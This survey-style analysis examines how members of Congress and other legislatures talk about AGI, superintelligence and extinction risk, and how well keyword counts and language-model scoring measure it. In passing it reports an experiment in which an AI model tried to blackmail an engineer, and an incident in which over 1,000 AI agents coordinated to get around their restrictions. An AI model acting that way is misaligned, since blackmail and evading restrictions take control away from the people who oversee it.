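Even a large effect would fit both interpretations, because people also speak more about a subject after learning about it. To tell whether members mean what they say, a researcher would need to see what they do without help. Useful signs would include raising superintelligence in a debate on defence or the budget, answering a hostile intervention in their own words, or continuing to speak about it a year after their last briefing. Comparing speeches with the text of ControlAI's briefings would show how much of each speech came from the briefings. Politically risky actions are probably the best evidence. A Labour MP who votes for Sobel's bill against the government's wishes would take a greater risk than one who reads out a supplied paragraph. An anonymous survey of signatories and other members could show whether they say the same things in private.

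## AGI and extinction risk in the US Congress

Published evidence on the US Congress is even thinner than the British figures, which rest on five proceedings. Searches in October 2026 found no series that counts AGI, superintelligence or extinction terms in floor speeches, hearings or bills, though one may exist. Researchers have counted mentions of AI in general, and Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, sorted the discussion at six Senate hearings into themes. Transcripts do show that members use the more specific terms, that many of these terms come from witnesses, and that a member who says "superintelligence" may want to ban it or to build it before China does.

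### The published counts

The oldest American series, in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, uses figures from Bloomberg Government, a research service, for 2001 to 2020. The report misleadingly labels them as mentions of AI in the Congressional Record, but the accompanying text describes them as mentions in bills, committee reports and reports by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), whose staff do research for members. For the Congress of 2019–20 it lists 173 bills, 70 committee reports and 243 CRS reports, so half of the 486 documents came from researchers rather than legislators. The tripling since the previous Congress is therefore weak evidence of what members said on the floor.

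In Stanford HAI's newer count, the number of witnesses at AI hearings rose from 5 in 2017 to 18 in 2022 and 131 in 2023, and was 102 in 2025. Industry's share rose from 13 percent in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37 percent in the one that began in 2025, or about 38 of the 102 witnesses in 2025. Over the same period, the government share fell from 35 to 10 percent and the academic share from 26 to 15 percent. The category "other", which includes nonprofits, was slightly larger than industry at 38 percent, so Stanford HAI's description of industry as the largest group is true only if "other" is excluded.

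Stanford HAI also sorts the witnesses into twelve subject areas, none of which is AGI or catastrophic risk. Most testimony on those topics probably falls under general AI governance (113 witnesses since 2017) or national security (74).

Any count of hearings also depends on how the hearings were chosen. *Hearings*, an unofficial online tracker, lists meetings with AI in the title or in the committee's name. It includes a May 2026 hearing on "court packing" (adding judges to the Supreme Court), apparently because the subcommittee that scheduled it also handles AI.

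Other researchers collect quotations. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a bipartisan group of four senators asking committees to define AGI and work out how likely and how dangerous it is. The quotation shows that senators have taken up the subject, but not how often they do, because the paper's statements were selected for their relevance.

| Source | Material | What it counts or sorts | Separate figures for AGI or extinction terms |
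|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* | Bills, committee reports and CRS reports, 2001–20 | Documents that mention "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" | None |
| Stanford HAI | Hearings on AI, 2017–25 | Witnesses, by sector and subject | None |
| Leach | Six Senate hearings, 2023–24 | Themes in what speakers say | None |

### Why hearings and floor speeches give different pictures

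Members mostly choose their own subjects for floor speeches, so a speech on AI catastrophe is fairly good evidence that the member, or at least the member's office, wanted to raise it. For example, no witness had prompted Brad Sherman when he told the House that AI might endanger the human race. Such speeches seem to be rare, and a handful of members may give most of them.

Committees choose the subject and witnesses for a hearing, but many of the words spoken there are the witnesses' own. If the average witness at an AI hearing said "AGI" twice (an invented figure), the growth from 18 witnesses in 2022 to 131 in 2023 would add 226 occurrences, even if no member used the term. Members also respond to testimony, so one witness who talks about superintelligence can lead several members to repeat the word.

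To record who raised AGI or extinction risk first in a hearing, a researcher can label each mention as made by a witness, by a member after a witness, or by a member before any witness. The third label doesn't prove that the member raised the subject independently of the witnesses, because members can usually read written testimony before a hearing, and some have already met the witnesses.

### The Oversight of AI hearings

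Leach studied "Oversight of AI", a series of six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leach used the transcripts and 15 hours of video recordings. She first listed the witnesses by affiliation and by the interest they represented. She then marked passages of one to six lines, most about three lines long, and grouped them into themes. As she worked, she wrote memos on the shared understandings of AI that the passages expressed.

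She found three ideas: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. She calls the third "AI nationalism". In her account, industry witnesses put these ideas forward and senators repeat them, often without the qualifications. Altman, for example, said AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems couldn't. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, later named curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal also thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he dismissed a pause in development because he didn't think one would happen.

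AGI is not one of the three themes. Leach criticises talk about it in her background section and conclusion, drawing on the linguist Emily Bender. She argues that companies pursuing AGI promise "everything machines", in Bender's phrase, and take credit for the successes of much narrower tools. The promised benefits are so large that present harms, such as discrimination and energy use, seem acceptable. On this view, legislators who talk about AGI are repeating industry hype, even if they are sincere. One of her examples is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who told the senators that success would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. In her quotation the words "in building AGI" are in square brackets, which suggests she added them, so a search for "AGI" would probably miss his original sentence.

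The study is good evidence that these ideas came up and that senators echoed witnesses. It is much weaker evidence of how common the ideas were, because Leach gives examples rather than frequencies and reports no second coder. One of her quotations suggests a different balance. At the hearing with Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Blumenthal mentioned AI's productive uses and then said "we haven't really talked about them much", so the senators had presumably spent most of the hearing on risks.

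Industry's share of the witnesses also depends on who counts as industry. Leach says in one place that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her appendix lists 21 people. It labels eight of them only as "tech industry" (38 percent). Adding everyone with a mixed or former industry label, such as Bengio and a former OpenAI employee, gives 13 (62 percent). Stanford HAI's figure for industry's share of witnesses at all AI hearings in the same Congress is 27 percent.

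The words criticized as hype can also express concern about safety. Leach herself notes that Bengio and Russell signed the 2023 letter asking companies to pause the training of the most powerful systems. Someone who expects AGI to be enormously powerful may want to slow it down for that reason. Critics can answer that warnings also promote the product, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports the view that "doomerism" is another form of hype for the industry.

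Word counts can't settle whether politicians who mention AGI are repeating a sales pitch, since both sides agree that politicians use the term. The policies they ask for are better evidence. A senator who mentions AGI to argue for subsidies may well be repeating a sales pitch, but one who wants to make AGI illegal probably isn't.

### The June 2025 hearing on China and AI

Leach's third theme was the official subject of a House hearing on 25 June 2025. In the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), members use the terms themselves. The figures below come from a hand count of the transcript from the opening to the end of Representative Ritchie Torres's questions.

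| Speaker | Role | "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence" | "ASI" or "superintelligence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raja Krishnamoorthi | Member | 6 | 0 |
| Neal Dunn | Member | 1 | 0 |
| Ritchie Torres | Member | 0 | 2 |
| Mark Beall, AI Policy Network | Witness | 1 | 5 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | Witness | 0 | 0 |
| Thomas Mahnken, defence analyst | Witness | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 8 | 7 |

Three of the eight members who spoke in this part used the terms, accounting for 9 of the 15 mentions. Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, used them before any witness had spoken. He showed a film clip of a rogue AI army, defined AGI, and announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act. One of his six mentions is the bill's title, and another is in a quotation attributed to OpenAI's chief scientist. He also referred to an earlier meeting with Clark, one of the witnesses.

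Clark, the witness from an AI company, used neither term. He said "powerful AI" six times, compared it to a country of geniuses in a data centre, and thought companies could build it by late 2026 or early 2027. That claim is at least as bold as most talk of AGI, but a search for the usual terms would miss it.

The vocabulary of superintelligence does seem to come from a witness, Beall. He told the committee that America was in two races, one with China for commercial dominance and another towards superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time. Torres said "artificial superintelligence" only after Beall had. Jill Tokuda spoke later and, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, said that Beall's testimony showed superintelligence to be one of the "largest existential threats that we face right now". She also asked whether a loss of control by any country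 could produce an independent AGI or ASI that the whole world would have to deal with.

Beall's spoken testimony also differs from his written testimony. In writing, Beall (2025) was glad that America had partly woken up to the "existential challenge" of the AI race, but at the hearing he said "strategic challenge". A search for "existential" finds only the written version, so the count depends on whether the published record includes written testimony. The June transcript marks a place for the written testimony. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), the record of an AI hearing that September, instead refers readers to a separate website for the written statements in its front matter.

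Two smaller problems affect counts by speaker and by turn. The transcript attributes one answer about data centres to Representative Johnson, who had asked the question, but the speaker was almost certainly Beall. Torres's five minutes are split into seven turns, only one of which mentions superintelligence. A floor speech with the same content would be a single turn, so mention rates per turn will look lower in hearings than on the floor.

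*Congress Asks Better Questions*, a member-by-member account of the hearing by the blogger thezvi, complains that most of the talk was about beating China. It also quotes Peter Wildeford, who called the hearing the most "AGI-serious" discussion in Congress's history. Both could be right, since Congress had seldom discussed AGI seriously before.

Competition with China affects what members mean when they express concern about AGI. Torres said that the first country to reach ASI would probably be the superpower of the century, and he wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. He was worried about losing the race, and nothing in his questions suggests that he was also worried about the dangers of an American ASI. Krishnamoorthi warned that China was trying to dominate AGI, but he also said that nobody should release American or Chinese AI until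 it is known to be safe. Coding both men simply as "concerned about AGI" would lose this difference.

Some of the members who sounded most worried used none of the terms. Dusty Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. Seth Moulton wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit adversaries' most extreme uses of AI. Dunn sounded most alarmed when he asked about an experiment in which an AI model tried to blackmail an engineer, but he used "AGI" only once, in a later question about which mistakes Congress might make.

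### From a roundtable to a proposed ban

The same problem arose in April 2026, when a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power. Representative Eli Crane, a Republican, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on Rep. Dave Min's website. His question is plainly about extinction or something close to it, but it contains none of the usual search terms. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill us, though he wanted the government to fund safety research. Other members asked about AI pornography, sensitive government data and energy use. A roundtable is also less formal than a hearing and may not produce an official transcript, so a researcher who relies on published hearings could miss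 the exchange.

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would have "superintelligence" in its title. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligent AI, and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules. People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the announcement calls the corporate death penalty. The announcement also cites the July incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents coordinated to get around their restrictions.

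Axios calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The two sponsors had not released the full text on the day they announced the proposal, so nobody could yet say how much support it would get.

The proposal complicates counting. The announcement adds nothing to a count until a member introduces the bill or talks about it in Congress. The release uses two names for the bill, the "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" and the "Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act", so an exact search for one misses the other. The ban, as the release describes it, also covers AI that could overthrow governments or subvert shutdown commands, so it is broader than the "smarter than any human" idea in Sanders's own post about the bill.

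The meaning of "AGI" may be shifting as well. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. In 2025 nearly all mentions in Congress referred to something that didn't exist yet, but later ones may refer to a product on sale.

The table sorts five American examples by what their sponsors or speakers want. The description of S. 2604, a Senate bill, comes from the unofficial summary site Congress Docket.

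| Speaker or measure | Term | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Torres, June 2025 | Superintelligence | That America reach it before China |
| S. 2604 | AGI | That the Defense Department plan how to adopt AGI and counter other countries' AGI |
| Senate AI working group, 2024 | AGI | That committees define it and assess its likelihood and risks |
| Krishnamoorthi's planned AGI Safety Act | AGI | That it be aligned with human values and obey the law |
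| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Superintelligence | A permanent worldwide ban |

The speakers in the first and last rows want opposite things. For Congress, it is probably more useful to code what a speaker wants done than whether the speaker sounds afraid. This separates calls to race ahead from calls for restraint, and members usually state what they want more clearly than what they fear.

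### Speeches that AI may have drafted

Members of Congress rarely write every word of their floor speeches, and some of their offices now seem to use AI. For *Likely AI Language Surged Across the Congressional Record*, Gillham (2026) ran an AI-text detector on every floor turn of more than 100 words from January 2025 to 17 August 2026. It flagged 1,116 of 13,338 turns in 2025 (8.4 percent) and 983 of 8,050 in 2026 (12.2 percent). In 2026 the rates were 14.8 percent in the House and 6.6 percent in the Senate, and they were higher for Republicans than for Democrats in both chambers. Of the 270 members with at least ten turns that year, 80 had none flagged and 25 had more than 40 percent flagged.

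Gillham founded and runs Originality.ai, which sells the detector, so he has a commercial interest in finding that AI text is common and that his product can spot it. He does say that a flag doesn't show who wrote a remark, and he suggests checking the official text and any video, and asking the member's office.

Decker, in *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, got a much lower figure for floor speeches using a different detector, Pangram. In the Congressional Record since January 2023, he found that AI had largely written about 3 percent of floor speeches and 26 percent of Extensions of Remarks, the section with most of the undelivered tributes. Including texts with substantial AI assistance almost doubles apparent use. Decker has commercial ties too, since Pangram gave him a substantial amount of detection for free. He has also withdrawn a finding that staff carry their AI habits from office to office,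 after finding an error in his statistics.

The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Decker's period starts earlier, when fewer offices used AI. He also doesn't report excluding short procedural turns, and including them would lower his percentage. The detectors and their cutoffs differ too. Even so, the gap between 3 percent and 8 to 12 percent is too large to treat either figure as the true share.

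Detector errors can change the picture a lot when the true share is small. If $q$ is the share of turns flagged, $f$ the share of human-written turns flagged by mistake, and $s$ the share of AI-written turns caught, then

$$\text{true share} = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

If Gillham's detector caught 90 percent of AI-written turns and wrongly flagged 1 percent of human ones (both rates are invented), the true share of AI-written turns would be about 8.3 percent in 2025 and 12.6 percent in 2026, close to what he reports. If it wrongly flagged 5 percent of human turns, the true shares would be only about 4.0 and 8.5 percent. The share rises in both cases, so the rise is more believable than the level, provided that the detector's error rate stayed the same.

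Speeches from before ChatGPT would give a direct estimate of $f$, because AI could have written almost none of them. Gillham's first version, published in August 2026, included material from 2020 onwards, but the September update starts in 2025. Decker says Pangram makes a point of having no false positives, but one of his readers doubts this. The doubt seems reasonable, because tributes and ceremonial speeches are so formulaic that human-written ones could easily sound machine-written.

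AI drafting tools may change how members talk about AGI and extinction without changing what they think. A staff member might ask a chatbot for a speech on AI regulation and get back a paragraph on "existential risk", which nobody in the office had thought to mention. The tool could also turn a blunt warning about human extinction into a sentence about "responsible innovation". Speechwriters and lobbyists have always supplied wording too, but they don't all work from the same few models. An update to one popular chatbot could change the wording in many offices at once and look like a shift in opinion.

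Decker found something similar on another subject. He had a language model rate how liberal or conservative each text was, and it rated AI-written text as more socially progressive within both parties. The difference was about 30 percent of the gap between the parties, even after he controlled for each member's ideology. He found no such difference in substantive bills. He suspects the difference reflects the AI companies' writing style and which texts members' offices give to AI.

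Neither study measures AGI terms, but a rough calculation with invented figures suggests how large the error might be. Suppose that 4 percent of human-written speeches about AI mention superintelligence, compared with 12 percent of AI-written ones. If the AI-written share rises from 8.4 to 12.2 percent, the overall mention rate rises from 4.7 to 5.0 percent, which is too little to explain a doubling. In the Extensions of Remarks, going from no AI-written text to 26 percent would raise the rate from 4 to 6.1 percent, an increase of about half with no change in anyone's views. This is a good reason to leave the Extensions out of a count, or at least to plot them separately.

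A researcher can also plot flagged and unflagged turns as separate lines. If mentions of superintelligence rise just as fast in the unflagged turns, drafting tools probably aren't the cause.

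## Scoring every member of Congress with language models

Searching for a few terms misses members of Congress who express worry about AGI in other words. An alternative is to collect what each member has said about AI and have a language model score it. zroe1 (2026) tried this for all of Congress in *What Washington Says About AGI*, posted under that username on the forum LessWrong on 16 January 2026.

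The study covers every kind of public statement, including podcasts, so it is a comparison for studies of the legislative record rather than one of them. Some of its evidence comes from Congress, such as Jill Tokuda's question about an independent AGI at the June 2025 hearing on China, which Transformer also quotes. But the study has no fixed body of text, so nobody can calculate a mention rate from it. A web search also finds more statements by members who are often in the news.

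### How the scoring works

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for statements by each member of Congress and saved quotations with notes. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored how "AGI-pilled" (slang for taking AGI seriously) each member is, how concerned they are about existential risk, and how much they focus on competition with China. zroe1 plotted the scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that follows Congress. Rerunning everything would cost about $300.

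The China scale runs from 0 to 100. Members get 0 if they don't mention China or don't think it relevant, 50 if China is one of several motives, and 100 if it is their only motive and they treat an AI race as a serious concern. A member who has never mentioned China therefore gets the same score as one who dismisses it. The score also depends on what else a member has said about AI. Someone whose only known remark on AI is about beating China can get 100, while someone who has given ten speeches on Chinese AI and one on deepfakes should get about 50.

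A commenter asked how the author had calibrated the AGI scores, since models are often bad at this kind of rating. zroe1 replied that the scores are noisy but contain "much more signal than noise", and that they average over the model's probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer and usually prints one of the likeliest. Averaging uses all the candidate scores instead. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, give the formula:

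$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{s} P(s)\,s}{\sum_{s} P(s)}$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability that the model answers with the score $s$. Suppose it gives 90 a probability of 0.6 and 30 a probability of 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 on answers that aren't scores. The average is (54 + 9)/0.9, or 70, while the most likely score is 90. The average is more cautious, but it doesn't show that the model gave 70 itself no probability. The split between 90 and 30 may reflect uncertainty about whether the member was endorsing a warning or only reporting it, which averaging can't resolve.

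Licht and colleagues tested several scoring methods against human judgments, including how much members grandstand in House hearings. When models simply printed a score, their answers bunched around a few numbers, which is especially likely on a scale of 0 to 100. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, improved the results, but it helped less when a model put nearly all its probability on one score, which happened often. Different models also agreed only moderately, so another model could have given members of Congress noticeably different scores from the same quotations.

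### What the scores show

Claude found no substantial quotations about AI for 151 members, or 28 percent of the 535 voting seats in Congress, and zroe1 left them out of the plots. Of the others, zroe1 writes that only "roughly 20" take AGI seriously, and names 21: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent. The plot shows no obvious party split.

The author also describes how worried each of the 21 is about safety, and here the parties differ.

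| Concern about safety, as zroe1 describes it | Democrats | Republicans | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, or mostly so | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Somewhat or maybe concerned | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Not concerned, or not clearly | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Most of the seven in the last row care mainly about losing an AI race to China. Democrats also make up most of the highest scorers in the wider plot of existential risk scores, although zroe1 says that the plot "looks mostly like noise". The difference between the parties also depends on very few people. If two Democrats and two Republicans had received the opposite label, the top row would show six Democrats and four Republicans instead of eight and two.

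The same plot seems to show a U shape, with more concern at both political extremes than in the middle. A commenter pointed out that polarization alone could produce this shape, because Congress has few moderates. If 5 percent of each group were very concerned, that would be 17 of 340 members away from the centre but only two of 40 moderates, so the plot would look emptier in the middle. zroe1 called this explanation reasonable and still suspected that the U was real, but admitted that there was no strong evidence for it.

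The post also claims that members who know the technology fear it. Bill Foster used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer is studying machine learning. But the post doesn't say how many members with technical backgrounds are unconcerned, and Beyer may have gone back to university because AI already worried him.

### How reliable the list is

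The post prints a quotation for 20 of the 21 members. For the other, Dan Crenshaw, it cites only a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI extinction risk. Only three of the 20 quotations, from Raja Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda and Pete Ricketts, use "AGI" or its full name. The rest can still be good evidence, because the method is supposed to find people who express the idea in other words. Brad Sherman, for instance, predicts new species with "intelligence which surpasses our own". Other quotations are much weaker evidence. Eric Burlison expects AI to be among the century's most consequential technologies, which somebody who thinks AGI is impossible could also say. The full dataset has more quotations and may contain a stronger one from him.

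The list also seems to leave people out. Ritchie Torres, who wanted America to reach superintelligence before China, isn't on it. Nancy Mace is, with a quotation about falling behind China in the AI race, so by that standard Torres should be too.

zroe1 checked every quotation in the post and many others, and found only one minor mistake. Spot checks of GPT-4o's scores also looked reasonable. What the study lacks is a human benchmark, meaning a set of members whom people scored independently. Le Mens and Gallego (2023), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, show what a fuller test looks like. Their models rated tweets from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). They averaged the ratings of 100 tweets from each of 98 senators and compared the results with the senators' voting records. They also had 597 people rate 900 other tweets from members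 of Congress. The best models' correlations with these benchmarks exceeded 0.90.

Le Mens and Gallego warn against skipping this step on other subjects. The warning applies strongly to AGI, because positions on it are probably harder to score than left-right ideology. Models were presumably trained on many examples of left-wing and right-wing language, and senators cast many votes that reveal their general ideology. There is no comparable voting record on AGI.

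Models may also be better at ranking politicians than at placing them on a scale. In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) asked seven models how much Japanese and South Korean parties emphasise various issues. When choosing which of four parties emphasised an issue most, the models were right 58.1 percent of the time, compared with 22.2 percent for the best fixed guess. When placing one party on a four-level scale, they were right 22.4 percent of the time, while always giving the same answer would have scored 37.9 percent.

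Those models answered from memory, while GPT-4o had quotations, so the result only partly applies to GPT-4o. Giving the models the correct levels raised their accuracy to 95.6 percent, but a quotation doesn't state the correct score. If GPT-4o shares their weakness, the claim that Democrats dominate the top of the existential risk ranking is more reliable than the claim that roughly 20 members take AGI seriously, because the second depends on where the cutoff falls on the scale.

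A replication could therefore ask the model which of two members sounds more concerned, and repeat this for many pairs. Licht and colleagues turn such comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i} + e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is member $i$'s estimated level of concern. Comparing every pair of the 384 members who have quotations would take 73,536 comparisons, but 22 per member, about the average in the House hearings data, would take only 4,224. This method beat plain scores in their tests, though averaged scores did even better. A person would still have to decide how high a member must rank to count as taking AGI seriously.

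As with AI-text detectors, errors matter most when the true share is small. Suppose that 20 of the 384 take AGI seriously. If the scoring finds 16 of them and wrongly includes 3 percent of the other 364, 11 of the 27 names on the list will be wrong. These rates are invented. Reading the quotations by hand should remove some of the errors.

In the comments, zroe1 agreed that a second pass to verify the data would be good and encouraged a reader to replicate the study. zroe1 also thought that even rerunning the scoring alone, with more specific instructions, might give much more useful results. That would take little work because the quotations are public, but it would not fill any gaps in Claude's search.

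### The 151 members without quotations

A missing quotation may mean that a member has said nothing about AI, or that Claude failed to find what they said. Neither is evidence that the member thinks AGI is far off. Many legislators specialise in farming or veterans' affairs and have little reason to share their views on superintelligence.

If the 21 names are right and none of the 151 take AGI seriously, the share of Congress that does is 4 percent (21 of 535). If all of the 151 do, it is 32 percent (172 of 535), which is very unlikely but can't be ruled out from the scores. If the 151 resemble everyone else, the share is about 5 percent, but that assumption can't be checked with these data.

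Researchers could easily investigate part of the gap by picking 30 of the 151 at random and searching for their statements by hand. If they found none, they could be 95 percent confident that Claude had missed statements from no more than about a tenth of the group, or 15 people. They still wouldn't know the silent members' private views.

### Other scorecards

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the AGI scores, but other scorecards rate politicians on AI in general. For NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur used statements and bills to sort 256 members by hand as critical, positive or mixed. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical. This party split is compatible with the lack of one on AGI, because members who take AGI seriously disagree about what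 to do.

Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) used an "AI-enabled model" to rate 161 primary candidates from −100 ("shut it down") to +100. Democrats averaged −31 and Republicans +34. Penta then simulated the elections 10,000 times and predicted that the winners would average −15, with a 90 percent range of −20 to −10. That range is probably too narrow because it ignores error in the ratings: the simulations vary who wins but apparently not the candidates' scores.

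A third scorecard, OpenPolicy AI's *All Politicians*, rates senators against international principles for AI governance. It gives 34 of the 100 senators exactly 80 percent, including both Sanders and the Republican Tommy Tuberville. Another nine have exactly 30 percent, eight of them with a stated confidence of 26 percent. According to OpenPolicy AI's *Our Scoring Formula*, every score traces back to a specific vote or quotation. The repeated values look more like defaults for senators with little evidence, though that is a guess. If they are defaults, a reader could mistake a lack of data for opposition. It is safer to leave out members with little evidence, as zroe1 did.

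### What members say, what they do and what they believe

A commenter on *What Washington Says About AGI* who had recently started working in policy warned that public statements differ from beliefs. Politicians can say that a problem concerns them and then vote against every bill about it, using some flaw in each as an excuse.

Mathur's experience shows how much a score can depend on which statement the scorer finds. She emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with her label, and anxious communications staff began to call. In response, NOTUS moved a dozen Democrats out of the "critical" category, which lowered the critical share of Democrats by about nine percentage points. One was Dave Min, who had warned at a roundtable that failing to deal with AI could lead to "a revolution on our hands". The statement he sent Mathur praised AI's "tremendous innovation" before mentioning safety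 and jobs. He may well believe both, but the change made the database better reflect how members' offices want them to appear, not necessarily what they think.

Staff and chatbots write some of the words that a scorer collects, both in floor speeches and elsewhere. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that congressional offices also use AI for news releases, hearing questions and amendments. The House lets offices use Claude for official work, so Claude may have written some of the quotations it collected.

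Members' later actions are more independent evidence. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, both on the January list, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would make developers of the most powerful AI keep the ability to shut it down, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Sanders, also on the list, announced his proposed ban on superintelligence in September, as Axios reported. But Greg Casar, who announced the ban with him, isn't on the list. Neither is Marsha Blackburn, who in March joined Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill on evaluating the risks of advanced AI. The list covers 4 percent of Congress, so including three of these five members is far better than chance, but five sponsors of prominent bills are too few to validate the scores.

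Hawley and Blumenthal are also on the list, but their bill dates from September 2025, so Claude could have used it as evidence and it isn't an independent check. Votes would be a better test because every member has to take a side or visibly abstain, but PolicyRisk lists no roll-call votes on the bill. Even a vote would partly reflect party pressure and the bill's details.

A confidential survey would give better evidence of what members privately believe. Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers, senior staff and other influential people in early 2026, and 51 percent put AI among the three areas most in need of more federal regulation. A similar survey of members of Congress could include questions about when they expect AGI and whether they think it could cause human extinction. Anonymous answers couldn't be used to check any one member's score, but they could show whether the share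 who take AGI seriously is closer to 4 percent or 32 percent.

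## Speeches from 33 parliaments and the problem of comparing countries

The scores for members of Congress depend on what a web search happened to find, and there are no independent human scores to check them against. Chueri and Törnberg (2026) avoid both problems in *Meeting the Coming Wave*. They collected 1,514,950 speech turns from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, had a language model sort the relevant ones, and compared its labels with human coders'. They studied speeches about AI and work. Their method would also suit an international count of AGI and extinction language, but some of its difficulties would be much worse there.

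### From 1.5 million speeches to 5,317

The 33 countries include most of western Europe, the United States, Argentina, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Taiwan. They are not a random sample, because Chueri and Törnberg chose countries whose official records they could split into individual speeches. The range is still unusually wide. Of the 61 older studies that Abercrombie and Batista-Navarro reviewed, only two compared legislatures, and nearly all used text in a single language.

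For each country, Chueri and Törnberg used plenary debates from the lower house, or from the only chamber if there was just one. They left out procedural remarks and everything the chair said.

They then searched the speeches with multilingual lists of words for AI, automation and algorithms. They made the lists broad because a later step can remove false hits but can't recover missed speeches. The search found 19,411 speeches, or 1.3 percent of the total.

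In the second stage, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview classified each of these speeches in its original language, using written coding instructions. A speech was "directly relevant" if it explicitly connected the technology to jobs, wages, skills, control in the workplace or similar matters. It was "indirectly relevant" if the link was looser, for instance through productivity. The model labelled 5,317 speeches as relevant, 3,076 of them directly.

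It also recorded whether each relevant speech described AI as a threat or an opportunity, and what response the speaker wanted. A speech could have two labels of each kind. The model was not given the speaker's party or the hypotheses, and it had to base every label on an explicit claim and save an excerpt as evidence. An extinction study should also save excerpts, since a person can check an excerpt in seconds but needs several minutes to check a speech.

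Human coders had revised the instructions over several rounds, using difficult cases from different countries. One recurring problem was separating general AI policy from policy on AI and work. Coders looking for mentions of extinction risk would need a similar rule for speeches about "AI safety", which can refer to anything from faulty chatbots to human extinction.

### How well the model matched human coders

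The main test used 538 speeches labelled by the lead human coder. The model's labels matched the coder's on 97.8 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.947, precision of 96.9 percent and recall of 95.7 percent. Those percentages imply the following numbers of speeches.

| | Human: about AI and work | Human: not about AI and work |
|---|---|---|
| Model: about AI and work | 156 | 5 |
| Model: not about AI and work | 7 | 370 |

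This agreement is excellent, and much higher than the agreement between human coders who sorted Croatian speeches into 22 topics, but a yes-or-no question about work is easier. The main benchmark also depends on one person, who presumably knew the instructions very well, so it mostly shows that the model can apply that person's understanding of them.

A second coder assessed 190 speeches that Chueri and Törnberg had selected to be difficult, including many borderline cases, earlier disagreements and rare categories. Agreement between the model and the coder fell to 85.8 percent, with disagreement on about 27 speeches, and kappa fell to 0.679. Chueri and Törnberg note that the set was not meant to estimate accuracy across the whole collection. However, it is probably the better guide for extinction and loss of control, because legislators' warnings are often vague about what AI might do and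 whether people could stop it.

Neither test is large enough to check each country. The 538 speeches average about 16 per parliament, so the model could be noticeably worse in Latvian than in English without much effect on the overall kappa.

### What the rise in AI speeches shows

AI speeches rose from 1.06 percent of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70 percent in the first four months of 2026. This count comes from a keyword search, which also caught some speeches about automation in general. The share of AI speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent over the same period.

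Multiplying these figures shows that speeches about AI and work tripled, from about 0.19 to 0.57 percent of all speeches. Other AI speeches rose from about 0.87 to 1.13 percent, an increase of roughly 30 percent. Speeches about work therefore account for about 60 percent of the total rise. Most speeches about extinction would be in the slower-growing group, although a speech can cover both jobs and extinction.

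The data also begin in January 2023, the second month after ChatGPT's release, so they have no baseline from before it. They can show how discussion of AI developed during the boom but not how much the boom changed it. Adding ParlaMint's earlier speeches would help only if the researcher selected both sets in the same way. In the study of British debates, the two sets were not selected in the same way.

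Some of the study's labels could mislead a reader looking for concern about dangerous AI. The "threat" category is mostly about work. Job losses and insecure incomes make up 53.1 percent of it, and another 19.5 percent is about "workplace control", the worry that employers will use AI to control workers. A further 14.8 percent is about falling behind in the AI economy, which is an argument for going faster. "Regulation and restriction" is also mostly about topics other than dangerous AI, and the largest is protection for copyright, creative work and the media (36.1 percent).

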